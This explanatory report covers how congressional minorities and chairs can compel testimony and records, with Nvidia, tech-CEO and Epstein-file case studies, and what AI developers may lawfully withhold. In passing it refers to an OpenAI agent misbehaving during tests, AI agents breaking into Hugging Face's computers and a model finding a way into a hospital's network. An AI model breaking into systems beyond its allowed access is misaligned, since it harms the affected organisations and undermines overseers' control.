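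Five Democrats and three Republicans (Mace, Scott Perry and Brian Jack) voted for the subpoena (House Oversight Committee, 2025). Republicans Higgins and Andy Biggs voted against it, and two other Republicans did not vote. If Mace, Perry and Jack had also voted against it, the vote would have tied 5–5 and the motion would have failed.

The Associated Press' *House subcommittee votes 8-2 to subpoena Justice Department for Epstein files* reports that Johnson was sending House members home a day early at the time, under pressure over the files from both President Trump and his own members. His control of the floor did not let him stop the subcommittee's vote, which suggests that a subpoena does not depend on the Speaker.

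The subcommittee also approved subpoenas for several prominent Democrats, including former President Bill Clinton, according to The Hill's *House panel approves subpoena of DOJ for Epstein files*. Those subpoenas made it easier for Republicans to present the whole package as even-handed.

Under the committee's rules, Comer, as chair of the full committee, still had to sign the subpoena after the vote (Peller, Parkinson and O'Brien (2025), *Justice Department faces subpoena over Epstein files by House Oversight Committee*). Robert Garcia, by then the committee's senior Democrat, wrote to Comer the day after the vote to ask him to issue it (Garcia (2025)). Comer issued it on 5 August, nearly two weeks after the vote, along with 10 others (Moore (2025), *House Oversight Committee subpoenas the Justice Department for Epstein files*). In September the committee published about 33,000 pages from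 the department, which Democrats complained were mostly public already. Lee's motion led to a subpoena, but the minority could not control how hard the chair would enforce it.

### Why nobody has tried this on an AI developer

No member of Congress appears to have moved to subpoena OpenAI, Anthropic or Google over AI safety. The two motions to subpoena Musk come closest, since he also founded the AI developer xAI, and DOGE had brought xAI's Grok model into government work. But Democrats wanted to question Musk about DOGE, not to obtain xAI's safety tests.

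Members who knew this tactic well signed the August letter to Johnson. They included Lynch and Lee, as well as Khanna and Delia Ramirez, who had each moved for a subpoena of their own on 18 September 2025.

| Date (2025) | Committee | Member | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | House Oversight | Connolly | Musk | Tabled, 20–19 |
| 5 June | House Oversight | Lynch | Musk | Tabled, 21–20 |
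| 23 July | House Oversight subcommittee on federal law enforcement | Lee | Justice Department's Epstein files | Passed, 8–2 |
| 18 September | House Oversight | Khanna | Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission | Tabled |
| 18 September | House Homeland Security subcommittee on oversight | Ramirez | Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security | Tabled, 5–3 |

All five motions targeted the Trump administration, which Republicans had an obvious reason to protect. Andy Ogles was among those who voted against Ramirez (House Subcommittee on Oversight, Investigations, and Accountability, 2025), but less than a year later he joined her in asking OpenAI for a briefing on the Hugging Face break-in. He might have found it much easier to vote for a subpoena to OpenAI than for one to a Republican cabinet secretary. A motion to subpoena OpenAI might still have failed, but it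 would have forced Republicans to say publicly whether they wanted the company's records.

Timing may explain part of the omission. The House was in recess when the letter went out in August, and it sat only briefly in September before leaving for the election campaign. The members may also have thought they could wait because they expected to win the majority. They had another opportunity on 1 December, when the House Science subcommittee held a hearing on the benefits of AI, but by then Democrats were a month from taking over.

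On the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, a minority member who forced a vote on a subpoena and lost could also make it harder for a sympathetic chair to issue it later. The chair can issue a subpoena alone only if the committee or subcommittee has not already rejected that specific request, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House committees most likely to question AI developers do not have this restriction.

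### Minority witnesses and discharge petitions

When a House committee holds a hearing, its minority members have a right to call their own witnesses on at least one day if a majority of them ask the chair before the hearing ends. Most Senate committees have a similar rule. In practice, the parties usually negotiate this in advance, and the minority picks one of the witnesses on the main panel.

This right does not include subpoena power. If Democrats had demanded a day of their own after the December hearing on the benefits of AI, they could have invited Altman, but he could have declined. A former employee or an outside researcher would have been more likely to testify. The right also applies only if the chair has called a hearing on the subject, so it would not have helped Casar in August.

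A discharge petition lets House members bring a bill or resolution to the floor without the consent of the committee or the Speaker. Any member can start one after a committee has held the measure for 30 legislative days (days on which the House formally sits), and it needs 218 signatures, a majority of the full House. Members could not issue a subpoena directly this way, but they could force a vote on a resolution creating a select committee on AI or directing an existing committee to investigate.

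Khanna and the Republican Thomas Massie used a petition in 2025 to force a vote on releasing the Epstein files. Adelita Grijalva of Arizona added the 218th signature on 12 November, after being sworn in. Johnson had waited seven weeks after her election to swear her in, saying that the House was not in session. The House then passed the bill 427–1, and it became law within days. The vote suggests that the leadership's control of the floor had held back a bill that hardly any member wanted to oppose in public.

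The petition achieved more than Lee's subpoena because it led to a law requiring publication. But it took more than two months and four Republican signatures, even though the subject dominated the news. AI safety has allies in both parties, but they disagree about what to do, and signing a petition against one's own Speaker is politically risky. Members would also have to agree on the text of a resolution first.

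A single senator can ask the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, but one objection blocks the request. Senator Mark Warner tried this on 29 September 2026 with a bill that would have required frontier AI developers to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was at immediate risk. Cruz objected, according to Roll Call, which stopped the bill that day. The bill would have given the government regular information about break-ins without a subpoena for each one.

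Groups of committee members can also bypass the chair, but only to request information from federal agencies. Under a 1928 law, an agency "shall" provide information requested by any seven members of House Oversight or any five members of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Democrats have enough members on both committees to request the information agencies have about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. An agency could resist by citing trade secrets, and it is unclear whether members could make it comply in court. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that such members could sue, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their case.

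### Bernie Sanders's briefing

On 16 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, held a private briefing on the dangers of AI. Sanders, who had introduced a bill to pause AI development, wrote to all senators that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions", according to Curi. His letter cited Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic because he thought neither it nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was taking the dangers seriously.

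Three speakers were due to brief senators for an hour: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026).

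Sanders had already held a public event in April with American and Chinese computer scientists, and complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*. Any member can organise such a panel without permission because it has no official standing. For the same reason, it cannot compel anyone to attend, and the speakers tend to be people who already want to warn the public.

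After the September briefing, Tegmark said that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously, according to *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026). His impression is weak evidence of a change because he spoke at the briefing and has campaigned for this for years. The number of senators who attended does not seem to be public.

The briefing replaced only the easier part of a hearing. Cotra could explain what the investigators had found, but nobody in the room could explain OpenAI's decisions on the company's behalf. Two weeks later, Chris Painter of METR described the same break-in publicly and under oath to Hawley's subcommittee.

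Sanders did have one formal option in the Senate. He is the ranking member of its Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, whose rules require the chair to call a closed meeting about investigative activity, including subpoenas, if any member asks for one. A request would have guaranteed him a discussion, but he would still have needed Republican votes for a subpoena.

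## How the threat of a subpoena brings in reluctant executives

Committee chairs can often get a witness to testify by threatening a subpoena, without issuing one. On 12 November 2026, three Republican House chairs gave Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, about a day to agree to an interview or be subpoenaed. Huang agreed, and on 1 December he answered questions under oath in a session that lasted nearly 12 hours. Two months earlier, Sam Altman had turned down an invitation from Josh Hawley, who had made no public threat.

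### What each side would rather avoid

Issuing a subpoena takes a committee time, especially in the Senate. Enforcing it against a witness who refuses is harder, because the chair then needs the full chamber's support and may face a court fight that outlasts the current Congress. A chair who issues a subpoena and then lets it drop will also find it harder to pressure the next company by threatening one.

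A subpoena brings a company bad publicity and reduces its control over how an executive testifies. An executive who agrees to an interview can negotiate the date, the subjects and who accompanies them. Under a subpoena, the committee chair sets most of those terms, and House rules can keep the company's lawyer out of a deposition. An executive who refuses to comply with the subpoena risks prosecution.

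Both sides therefore usually prefer an accommodation, a negotiated agreement on what the witness or company will provide and on what terms. Lawyers and committee staff work it out in private, so the public tends to see only the opening demand and the result.

| Term | What the committee usually wants | What the company usually wants |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Soon, while the subject is in the news | Later, once its own review is finished |
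| Setting | A public hearing for attention, or a closed session for detail | A closed session |
| Oath | Yes | No |
| Scope | A broad subject and a long period | A short list of agreed topics |
| Witness | The chief executive | A policy or security executive |
| Documents | Copies that it can keep and publish | Supervised reading, with no copies |

The committee and the company can trade one term of the testimony for another. A committee that mainly wants detail might agree to question the chief executive off camera in return for a full day of testimony.

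Documents leave the most room for compromise. For example, if OpenAI objected that publishing its test logs would be a security risk, a committee could offer to have its staff read them at a law firm's office, where they could take notes but not make copies. That would address most of the company's security concern.

Sometimes a company wants a subpoena. If a contract or privacy promise prevents it from volunteering records, a "friendly" subpoena gives it a legal reason to hand them over. An AI developer whose logs contain another company's data could be in this position.

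### Nvidia's chief executive and its lawyer

The Nvidia inquiry was about chip exports and security rather than the safety of AI models. Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers use, and the United States restricts sales of the most advanced ones to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia's chips, is under investigation for smuggling them to China and denies wrongdoing, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). In early November, news reports linked Nvidia's Huang to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who US officials say had contact with Chinese intelligence.

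The three chairs were Brian Mast of the Foreign Affairs Committee, Rick Crawford of the Intelligence Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). They asked Huang for a joint closed-door briefing on 18 November and gave him until 11 November to accept or suggest another date, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026). The request was mild, but EconoTimes' *House Panels Seek Nvidia CEO Briefing as Subpoena Prospect Emerges* (2026) cited a Reuters report that lawmakers were unlikely to accept Nvidia's general counsel, its top lawyer, in Huang's place.

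Mast and Moolenaar started talking about subpoenas before Huang's deadline to reply. Mast was prepared to issue one if Huang missed it, according to ABC News' *House Republicans consider issuing subpoena to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Moolenaar told Fox Business that there would "likely be subpoenas". Either chair could have issued a subpoena without a committee vote.

Their threat had an obvious weakness, because Republicans would lose the House in less than eight weeks. A subpoena would probably lapse in January and Democrats would have to issue it again, as the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) pointed out in *美众院施压黄仁勋* (2026). Huang's lawyers could have tried to delay until then.

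Huang did not publicly accept by the deadline, and by 12 November he had resigned. Republicans were by then negotiating over his appearance, according to CBS News' *GOP lawmakers push Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to appear before Congress* (2026).

The chairs wrote again that day, this time asking for transcribed interviews with Huang on 1 December and with Tim Teter, the general counsel, on 2 December. Huang had until 8 p.m. on 13 November to accept in writing "or a subpoena will be issued", according to the news agency IANS (2026). The topics included chip smuggling, foreign military use of AI chips, and reports that companies had interfered in export-control investigations.

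When they announced these letters, the chairs also called on Congress to pass four bills as part of the annual defence bill, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). Calling for legislation would have helped them show a legislative purpose if Huang had gone to court.

On 17 November the chairs announced that both men had "voluntarily agreed" to the interviews (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress*, 2026). No House committee appears to have subpoenaed either of them. The Justice Department, however, subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness around this time (Stanciuc, *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*, 2026).

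Nvidia's settlement with three chairs did not stop a fourth from making his own request. On 18 November Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked the company's interim chief executive for a separate briefing by 2 December, according to the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*. The announcement did not mention a subpoena.

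Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, after President Trump became involved. Huang later testified that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have the administration reassure Nvidia's board. A House Intelligence spokesperson said this "changes nothing" about the interview (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), though the chairs could have taken it as a hint to drop the matter. House Republicans had shown much less independence over the Hugging Face break-in.

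### What twelve hours of questions produced

Huang's interview was private but under oath, which is unusual for a transcribed interview. Both parties took part, with the chairs and ranking members of the Foreign Affairs and China committees attending, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The Intelligence Committee was also part of the agreement, but the announcements about the transcript mention only the other two committees.

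The closed session gave Huang little privacy. Members described his answers to reporters the same evening, and the two committees published a 253-page transcript three days later.

Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). That is about one such answer per page. He could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped. The committee complained in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) that he had had 27 days to prepare.

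A chief executive might honestly not know one customer's order history. But testifying under oath also gives executives a reason to say they don't remember, because that is even harder to disprove than an evasive answer.

The length of the session did help. When asked whether Alice Huang had ever had unmonitored access to his devices, Huang first said he did not believe so. Under further questioning, he said he believed he had once fallen asleep in a room with her and his devices, in Shanghai in 2024. A member with five minutes at a public hearing would probably not have gotten the second answer.

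Huang also changed his position on smuggling. In 2025, when he was not under oath, he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He now said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee presented this as an admission, which is a generous reading, since accepting that somebody smuggled chips does not mean accepting that Nvidia knew. Huang insisted that the company had complied with export law, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026).

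Huang repeatedly referred questions about export compliance to Teter. Lawmakers said Huang had told them that "the buck stopped with him", according to ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026). Teter was a sensible second witness in any case, because he oversees Nvidia's legal, lobbying and compliance work (AFP, *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny*, 2026).

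In his interview the next day, Teter testified that he had put Megaspeed on Nvidia's "no-sell" list after it refused to let Nvidia into its Malaysian facilities for compliance checks, and that he had told Huang "right away", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026). Huang had said the day before that he did not know the reason for the decision. Teter also said that when Nvidia bars a customer, it does not automatically tell the manufacturers who build its chips into computers. A barred company might therefore still get the chips through a manufacturer, and Congress could write a rule to prevent that.

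The committees might have learned more by questioning Teter first, so that they could ask Huang about his account. They might also have requested records earlier, since the chairs' public requests were for testimony and Huang said he routinely deleted his messages. Moolenaar's House Select Committee on the CCP recounted that it had previously requested documents about Nvidia's dealings with the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and used them in a letter detailing Nvidia's technical support.

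Mast called Huang's answers "certainly not satisfactory", and Moolenaar had hoped he would be "more transparent". After Teter's interview, the two chairs said they had "more questions" about how Huang ran Nvidia. They also wanted export-control legislation before the end of the year, so their lists of highlights are partly advocacy. NPR found much of Huang's transcript familiar when it came out. The published highlights show weaknesses in Nvidia's checks on its customers but do not prove that Huang knowingly let chips reach China.

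On 3 December Huang also testified at a livestreamed hearing of the Senate Banking Committee. A year earlier he had met its members privately to argue against limits on chip sales, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had objected that he should "testify publicly and under oath" (The National, 2025). He appeared at a public hearing only because of a scandal, and by then he had already given the House most of the same answers.

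### Facebook, Google and Twitter in 2020

In the autumn of 2020, Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, invited the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter to testify about the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. They declined. Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, at first opposed subpoenas because she feared Republicans were trying to scare the companies out of removing misinformation before the election.

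Wicker won her over by widening the scope to include privacy and the companies' effect on the news media. On 1 October the committee voted unanimously to authorise subpoenas for Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Jack Dorsey. Within days all three agreed to appear, so Wicker did not need to serve the subpoenas.

The most important compromise was between the two senators. If Cantwell had kept her party opposed, the companies could have dismissed the subpoenas as an election stunt. After a unanimous vote, they could not count on Democrats to protect them, and Wicker could issue the legal order just by signing it.

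They testified by video on 28 October, six days before the election. Republicans accused the companies of censoring conservatives, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, called the hearing a sham and refused to ask questions. Wicker had brought in three of the country's most powerful executives at short notice, but he had much less control over how his colleagues used the hearing.

### Discord, Snap and X in 2023 and 2024

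In November 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee had to resort to subpoenas for the heads of Discord, Snap and X, who would not agree to appear at a hearing on the sexual exploitation of children online even after weeks of negotiation. Dick Durbin, the Democratic chair, and Lindsey Graham, the Republican ranking member, announced the subpoenas. Under the committee's rules, no vote was needed because Durbin and Graham agreed.

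Lawyers normally accept a subpoena on an executive's behalf. Discord and X refused to, so the committee asked the US Marshals Service to deliver the subpoenas in person. The refusal only embarrassed the companies, and Durbin described it again at the start of the hearing.

The committee agreed to move the hearing from 6 December to 31 January 2024, and in return it got five chief executives on one panel. Zuckerberg and TikTok's Shou Zi Chew came voluntarily. The subpoenas to their competitors may have helped persuade them by showing that the committee would subpoena executives who refused.

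Under pressure from Hawley, Zuckerberg stood up and apologised to parents in the audience. Snap had announced its support for the Kids Online Safety Act a few days before the hearing, perhaps because of the subpoenas that brought in the witnesses. The Senate passed a version of the bill in July, but the House did not vote on it before the Congress ended.

### Documents about alleged censorship in 2025

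In 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, wanted documents rather than testimony. In February he subpoenaed eight technology companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, for their communications with foreign governments about restricting speech. In March he subpoenaed Alphabet again for records of its contacts with the Biden administration.

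A week later Jordan sent letters to 16 companies that develop or use AI, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. He asked whether Biden officials had pressed them to censor lawful speech in their AI systems, and gave them two weeks to produce records going back to January 2020. Frontier AI developers have therefore already received a document request from a chair who could subpoena them on his own authority, though it concerned political censorship rather than dangerous models. Little is public about what OpenAI and Anthropic sent in response.

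The companies had good reason to take Jordan seriously. In July 2023 he had scheduled a committee vote on holding Zuckerberg in contempt over an earlier subpoena for Meta's records. He called off the vote after Meta produced internal documents and promised to cooperate.

Alphabet gave Jordan his clearest success. In September 2025 its lawyers wrote to him that Biden officials had pressed the company to remove content that did not break its rules. They also said YouTube would give some people it had banned under since-dropped policies a chance to return. Jordan credited his investigation. But Republicans now controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, and Alphabet had other reasons to please them, so the subpoenas may have mattered less than he suggested.

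Demands for documents also tend to end less clearly than demands for testimony. Everyone can see when a witness doesn't appear at a hearing, but a company can send thousands of pages in batches, black out parts of them and leave the important messages until last, and the committee may not know what is missing.

### What made the threats credible

In all four cases, the person threatening a subpoena either could issue it alone or had already secured the other party's agreement. Greg Casar and his fellow signatories could do neither in August 2026.

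The chairs in the Nvidia case also gave Huang a precise choice. Their first letter set a deadline, and Mast and Moolenaar talked about subpoenas on television and to reporters. Their second letter set an exact hour and stated what would happen if he missed it. Huang could have treated the first letter as a starting point for negotiation, but if he had ignored the second, the chairs would have had to issue a subpoena or look foolish.

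Support from both parties seems to have mattered even more, because it made stalling less useful. A subpoena issued in mid-November would have expired in about seven weeks, and a court was unlikely to settle a dispute by then. Stalling would have made sense if Democrats had been friendlier, but they had their own plans to investigate Nvidia. The Democratic chair who replaced the Republican one could have issued Huang a new subpoena.

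It is hard to say how much the ultimatum achieved. Nvidia's board was conducting its own investigation and had promised to cooperate, the company depends on government decisions about which chips it may sell abroad, and Huang may have wanted to clear his name. But the timing suggests that the threat helped, because a week passed after the polite letter without a public agreement, and one came within five days of the ultimatum.

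A House chair could write the same letter to Altman, but few Republicans have wanted to. Chip smuggling to China already breaks American law and alarms both parties, and Congress had bills about it ready to pass. The break-in at Hugging Face could be described as a security failure just as easily, but many Republicans worry that investigating American AI developers would slow them down.

A chair who wanted to investigate OpenAI could improve on the Nvidia interviews by asking for records first and questioning the chief executive, Sam Altman, last. The obvious first request would be for the internal messages of the OpenAI team that noticed an agent misbehaving in late May. Committee staff could then interview that team and the company's security staff before asking Altman what he had known and why the tests continued.

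## What a company may lawfully withhold from a committee

If a House chair subpoenaed the messages of the OpenAI team that noticed a misbehaving agent in late May, the company could lawfully refuse only if the subpoena were defective or a recognised privilege covered the messages. Much of what a frontier developer most wants to protect, including its trade secrets, has no such privilege, so keeping it private depends on the committee's willingness to compromise.

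### The limits the Supreme Court has set

In 1924 a Senate committee was investigating why Harry Daugherty, the former attorney general, had failed to prosecute corruption. It subpoenaed his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio. Mally ignored two subpoenas, and a Senate officer arrested him. A lower court freed him because it thought the Senate was really putting the attorney general on trial.

In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. It reasoned that Congress cannot legislate wisely without information, and that people often refuse or answer inaccurately when they are merely asked for it, so the power to make laws included a power to compel evidence. Congress could clearly pass laws about the Justice Department, so the Court presumed that the Senate had a legislative purpose, even though the inquiry might also expose a crime. But it repeated an older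 rule that Congress has no general power to look into private affairs.

In 1954 John Watkins, a union organiser, testified before a subcommittee of the House Committee on Un-American Activities. He spoke freely about himself but refused to identify people who had left the Communist Party. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957) the U.S. Supreme Court overturned his conviction for contempt. Refusing to answer is a crime only if the question is "pertinent to the question under inquiry", and the subcommittee had never made clear what it was inquiring into. The government argued that the subject was Communism in labour unions, but seven of the 30 people on the subcommittee's list had no connection with unions. If a witness objects that a question is irrelevant, the committee must explain the subject and how the question relates to it. The Court also said that Congress may not "expose for the sake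 of exposure", although it would not strike down a valid inquiry because of members' motives alone.

Two years later, in *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), the Supreme Court upheld a six-month sentence for a former college teacher who had refused to tell the same committee whether he was a Communist. He relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech and association. The Court weighed his interest in privacy against the government's interest in the information and ruled for the government. After these two cases, a witness could insist that the committee explain a question, but would usually then have to answer it.

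A company can seldom get a court to rule before it has to decide whether to comply. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), an antiwar group sued to stop a Senate subcommittee from getting its bank records. The Supreme Court refused to block the subpoena because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, which includes issuing subpoenas. Such lawsuits could also delay an inquiry for years. To challenge a subpoena in court, a recipient must therefore normally refuse to comply and raise its objections if it is prosecuted or sued, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

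Courts are more willing to hear a company's challenge when a committee demands the company's records from a third party. If a committee subpoenaed OpenAI's logs from a cloud provider, OpenAI could not protect them by refusing to comply, so it might sue the provider to block their release. A court would hear the case, but OpenAI could still lose.

President Trump sued in this way after House committees subpoenaed his banks and accountants. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena was broader than necessary, how strong the evidence of a legislative purpose was, and how much the subpoena would burden the president. The Court required this extra scrutiny because Congress and the president are rival branches of government. That reasoning does not apply to a company, and the Congressional Research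 Service thinks the test covers only presidents' records. OpenAI's lawyers could cite *Mazars*, but a judge would probably apply the easier test from *McGrain*.

### Objections to the inquiry itself

OpenAI would almost certainly lose an argument that an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in lacked a legislative purpose. Congress can regulate AI developers, and senators have already proposed bills on liability, independent audits and incident reporting. A committee doesn't have to say in advance what law it has in mind. If a chair announced that the aim was to punish OpenAI, the company's lawyers could cite that statement, since Congress may not use a subpoena for law enforcement. But a judge would still be reluctant to question the motives behind an otherwise plausible purpose.

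Executives have a better case for refusing questions about their private lives, although a private matter can become relevant. For example, a question about whether Alice Huang had been alone with Jensen Huang's devices is personal, but also relevant to whether Congress should tighten security rules for chip exporters.

A company could also argue that it is facing the wrong committee. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the reversal of a contempt conviction because a committee authorized to investigate lobbying had demanded information from someone who had only tried to influence public opinion. This objection would have been most useful against Josh Hawley's subcommittee, which covers disaster management. It would not work against the House Oversight Committee, which can investigate any matter.

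A company may also have a defence if a committee breaks its own rules. In *Gojack v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the committee's rules required a majority to approve any major investigation, and no such approval had been obtained. If the chair of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations opened an investigation without the ranking member's approval, OpenAI could have a similar defence.

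Pending lawsuits do not excuse a company from answering. The oil magnate Harry Sinclair refused to answer senators' questions about his leases of government oil reserves, partly because the government was already suing over them. In *Sinclair v. United States* (1929), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, reasoning that Congress may seek information for legislation even if it would also help in a lawsuit. The Court also held that his good-faith reliance on his lawyers' advice was no defence. OpenAI therefore could not refuse to produce its safety records just because state attorneys general are suing it. Complying would still carry considerable practical risk. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that states and plaintiffs' lawyers may use committee reports to build their own cases.

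According to the Congressional Research Service, nobody has yet persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down a committee's subpoena, or to overturn a conviction for contempt of Congress, on First Amendment grounds. First Amendment objections can still sway members of Congress. In 1971 Frank Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS, refused to give a House subcommittee unused footage from a documentary about the Pentagon. The full committee voted 25–13 to recommend contempt, but the House sent the matter back to the committee after members worried about the effect on the press.

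An AI developer's First Amendment argument would be strongest if a committee demanded users' conversations, records of the company's dealings with advocacy groups, or an explanation of why its chatbot gave particular political answers. The argument would be weaker for logs of AI agents breaking into another company's computers, which have little to do with anyone's speech or beliefs.

### Objections to particular records and questions

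**Trade secrets.** No privilege lets a company keep its training methods from Congress, even if they would be valuable to a rival. Companies often cite the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose confidential business information without authority. The Congressional Research Service found nothing in the law's history to suggest that Congress meant it to apply to Congress. Federal courts have also held that a law against public disclosure doesn't justify withholding documents from Congress, because giving them to a committee is not the same as publishing them. Committees still have reason to handle trade secrets carefully, and many will accept redactions.

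**Model weights and dangerous test results.** A model's weights are the numbers that encode what it has learned, and someone who stole them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The law still has no general exemption for them. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a company cannot classify its own research by labelling it sensitive. Even classification probably wouldn't be a legal ground for refusing a committee.

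The practical case for withholding weights is much stronger. A committee would learn very little from the raw numbers, and congressional offices are a poor place to store them. Test results are different, because members need to know what a model can do. A company could disclose that a model found a way into a hospital's network and leave out the instructions for repeating the attack. If it withheld the whole report on security grounds, it would seem to be hiding the result.

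**Legal advice.** The attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice. Committees say it does not bind them, because judges developed it for court cases and the Constitution does not guarantee it. *House Rules* (2022), a law review article, defends this position. Under the House Science Committee's rules, the chair decides privilege claims, subject to appeal to the committee.

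Judges have begun to hint at the opposite view. In *Mazars* the Supreme Court remarked that recipients of congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep common-law privileges, including for communications with their lawyers. On 21 July 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington repeated the point when it upheld the contempt conviction of Peter Navarro, a former White House aide. Neither court needed the remark to decide its case, so neither remark binds other courts. King & Spalding's *Quite a Privilege* (2026) calls the remarks helpful to companies but acknowledges that no federal appeals court has settled the question. In 2023 a trial judge read *Mazars* to mean only that a witness may claim the privilege and the committee may overrule the claim.

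Committees usually respect attorney-client privilege, so disputes over it rarely escalate. When deciding whether to respect it, they consider how relevant the advice is, whether they can get the information elsewhere, and how cooperative the company has been. OpenAI could probably withhold its lawyers' views on its liability for the break-in, but not the underlying facts. Copying a lawyer into an email about test results doesn't make the results privileged. If OpenAI had its lawyers write the only full account of the incident, a committee would have a stronger reason to demand that account.

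A company that voluntarily gives privileged advice to a committee also risks that a court may decide it has waived the privilege against everyone else. King & Spalding therefore advises companies to document that the committee compelled them to hand it over. In the 1990s, President Clinton and Hillary Clinton gave a Senate committee notes of a meeting with their lawyers only after the committee agreed that doing so would not waive the privilege.

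**Self-incrimination.** The Fifth Amendment lets individuals refuse to give testimony that could help convict them of a crime. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations do not have this right. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), an employee who keeps a company's records also cannot refuse to produce them because doing so would be personally incriminating. OpenAI therefore could not use the Fifth Amendment to withhold its logs.

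The Fifth Amendment could help Sam Altman or one of his engineers if they reasonably feared that an answer might lead to prosecution. They would not have to be guilty or admit to anything, but the public may still assume they did something wrong. On 29 July 2026, Anthony Fauci, the former government infectious-disease expert, invoked the Fifth Amendment more than 100 times in three hours before a Senate committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Risky Fifth*.

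A witness generally has to claim the Fifth Amendment privilege question by question, and can lose it by admitting something incriminating and then refusing to give the details. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fifth Amendment Privilege Against Self-Incrimination* (2026) explains that Congress can override the privilege by obtaining a court order for immunity, which requires a majority vote in either chamber or a two-thirds vote of the committee. Prosecutors then cannot use the testimony, or evidence derived from it, against the witness except for offences such as perjury. A committee would do well to seek immunity for an engineer who knew a lot and had done little wrong, but not for one against whom prosecutors were preparing a case, because they would have to prove that all their evidence came from other sources.

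### After the company hands over its documents

Morrison Foerster advises companies to assume that anything they give Congress will become public. Committees control their own records and can quote them at hearings or print them in reports. In July 2020 a House Judiciary subcommittee published internal Facebook emails in which Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying Instagram to neutralise a competitor.

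A company that objects has almost no legal remedy, because the Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put them in its record. The Supreme Court ruled that the clause protected Gravel's conduct at the meeting, but not his arrangements with a private publisher.

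House and Senate rules offer some protection. The House can close a hearing if disclosure would endanger national security, compromise law enforcement or break a law or House rule, and a committee must vote before it releases testimony from a closed session. Senate rules also let committees close a meeting to protect certain trade secrets. According to Covington, the chair of the House Armed Services Committee must set up procedures to prevent unauthorised disclosure of companies' proprietary information. But none of these rules lets a company block publication.

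A chair can promise confidentiality, but the company could not normally sue if the chair broke that promise. House rules also give every member access to committee records, so a document that OpenAI gave to one chair could reach any other member. The safest way to share the most sensitive records is therefore to let the committee read them under supervision, without making copies. For documents the committee keeps, the company can ask for redactions, advance notice of publication and a written statement that it has not waived any privilege. Chairs have some reason to honour such terms, because a company whose secrets they leaked would cooperate much less next time.

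### Employees who want to speak

A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract to keep a company's information confidential. It is very unlikely to excuse an employee from testifying under a subpoena, because a private contract cannot cancel a legal duty to give evidence. A company that used threats to stop an employee from testifying might commit obstruction.

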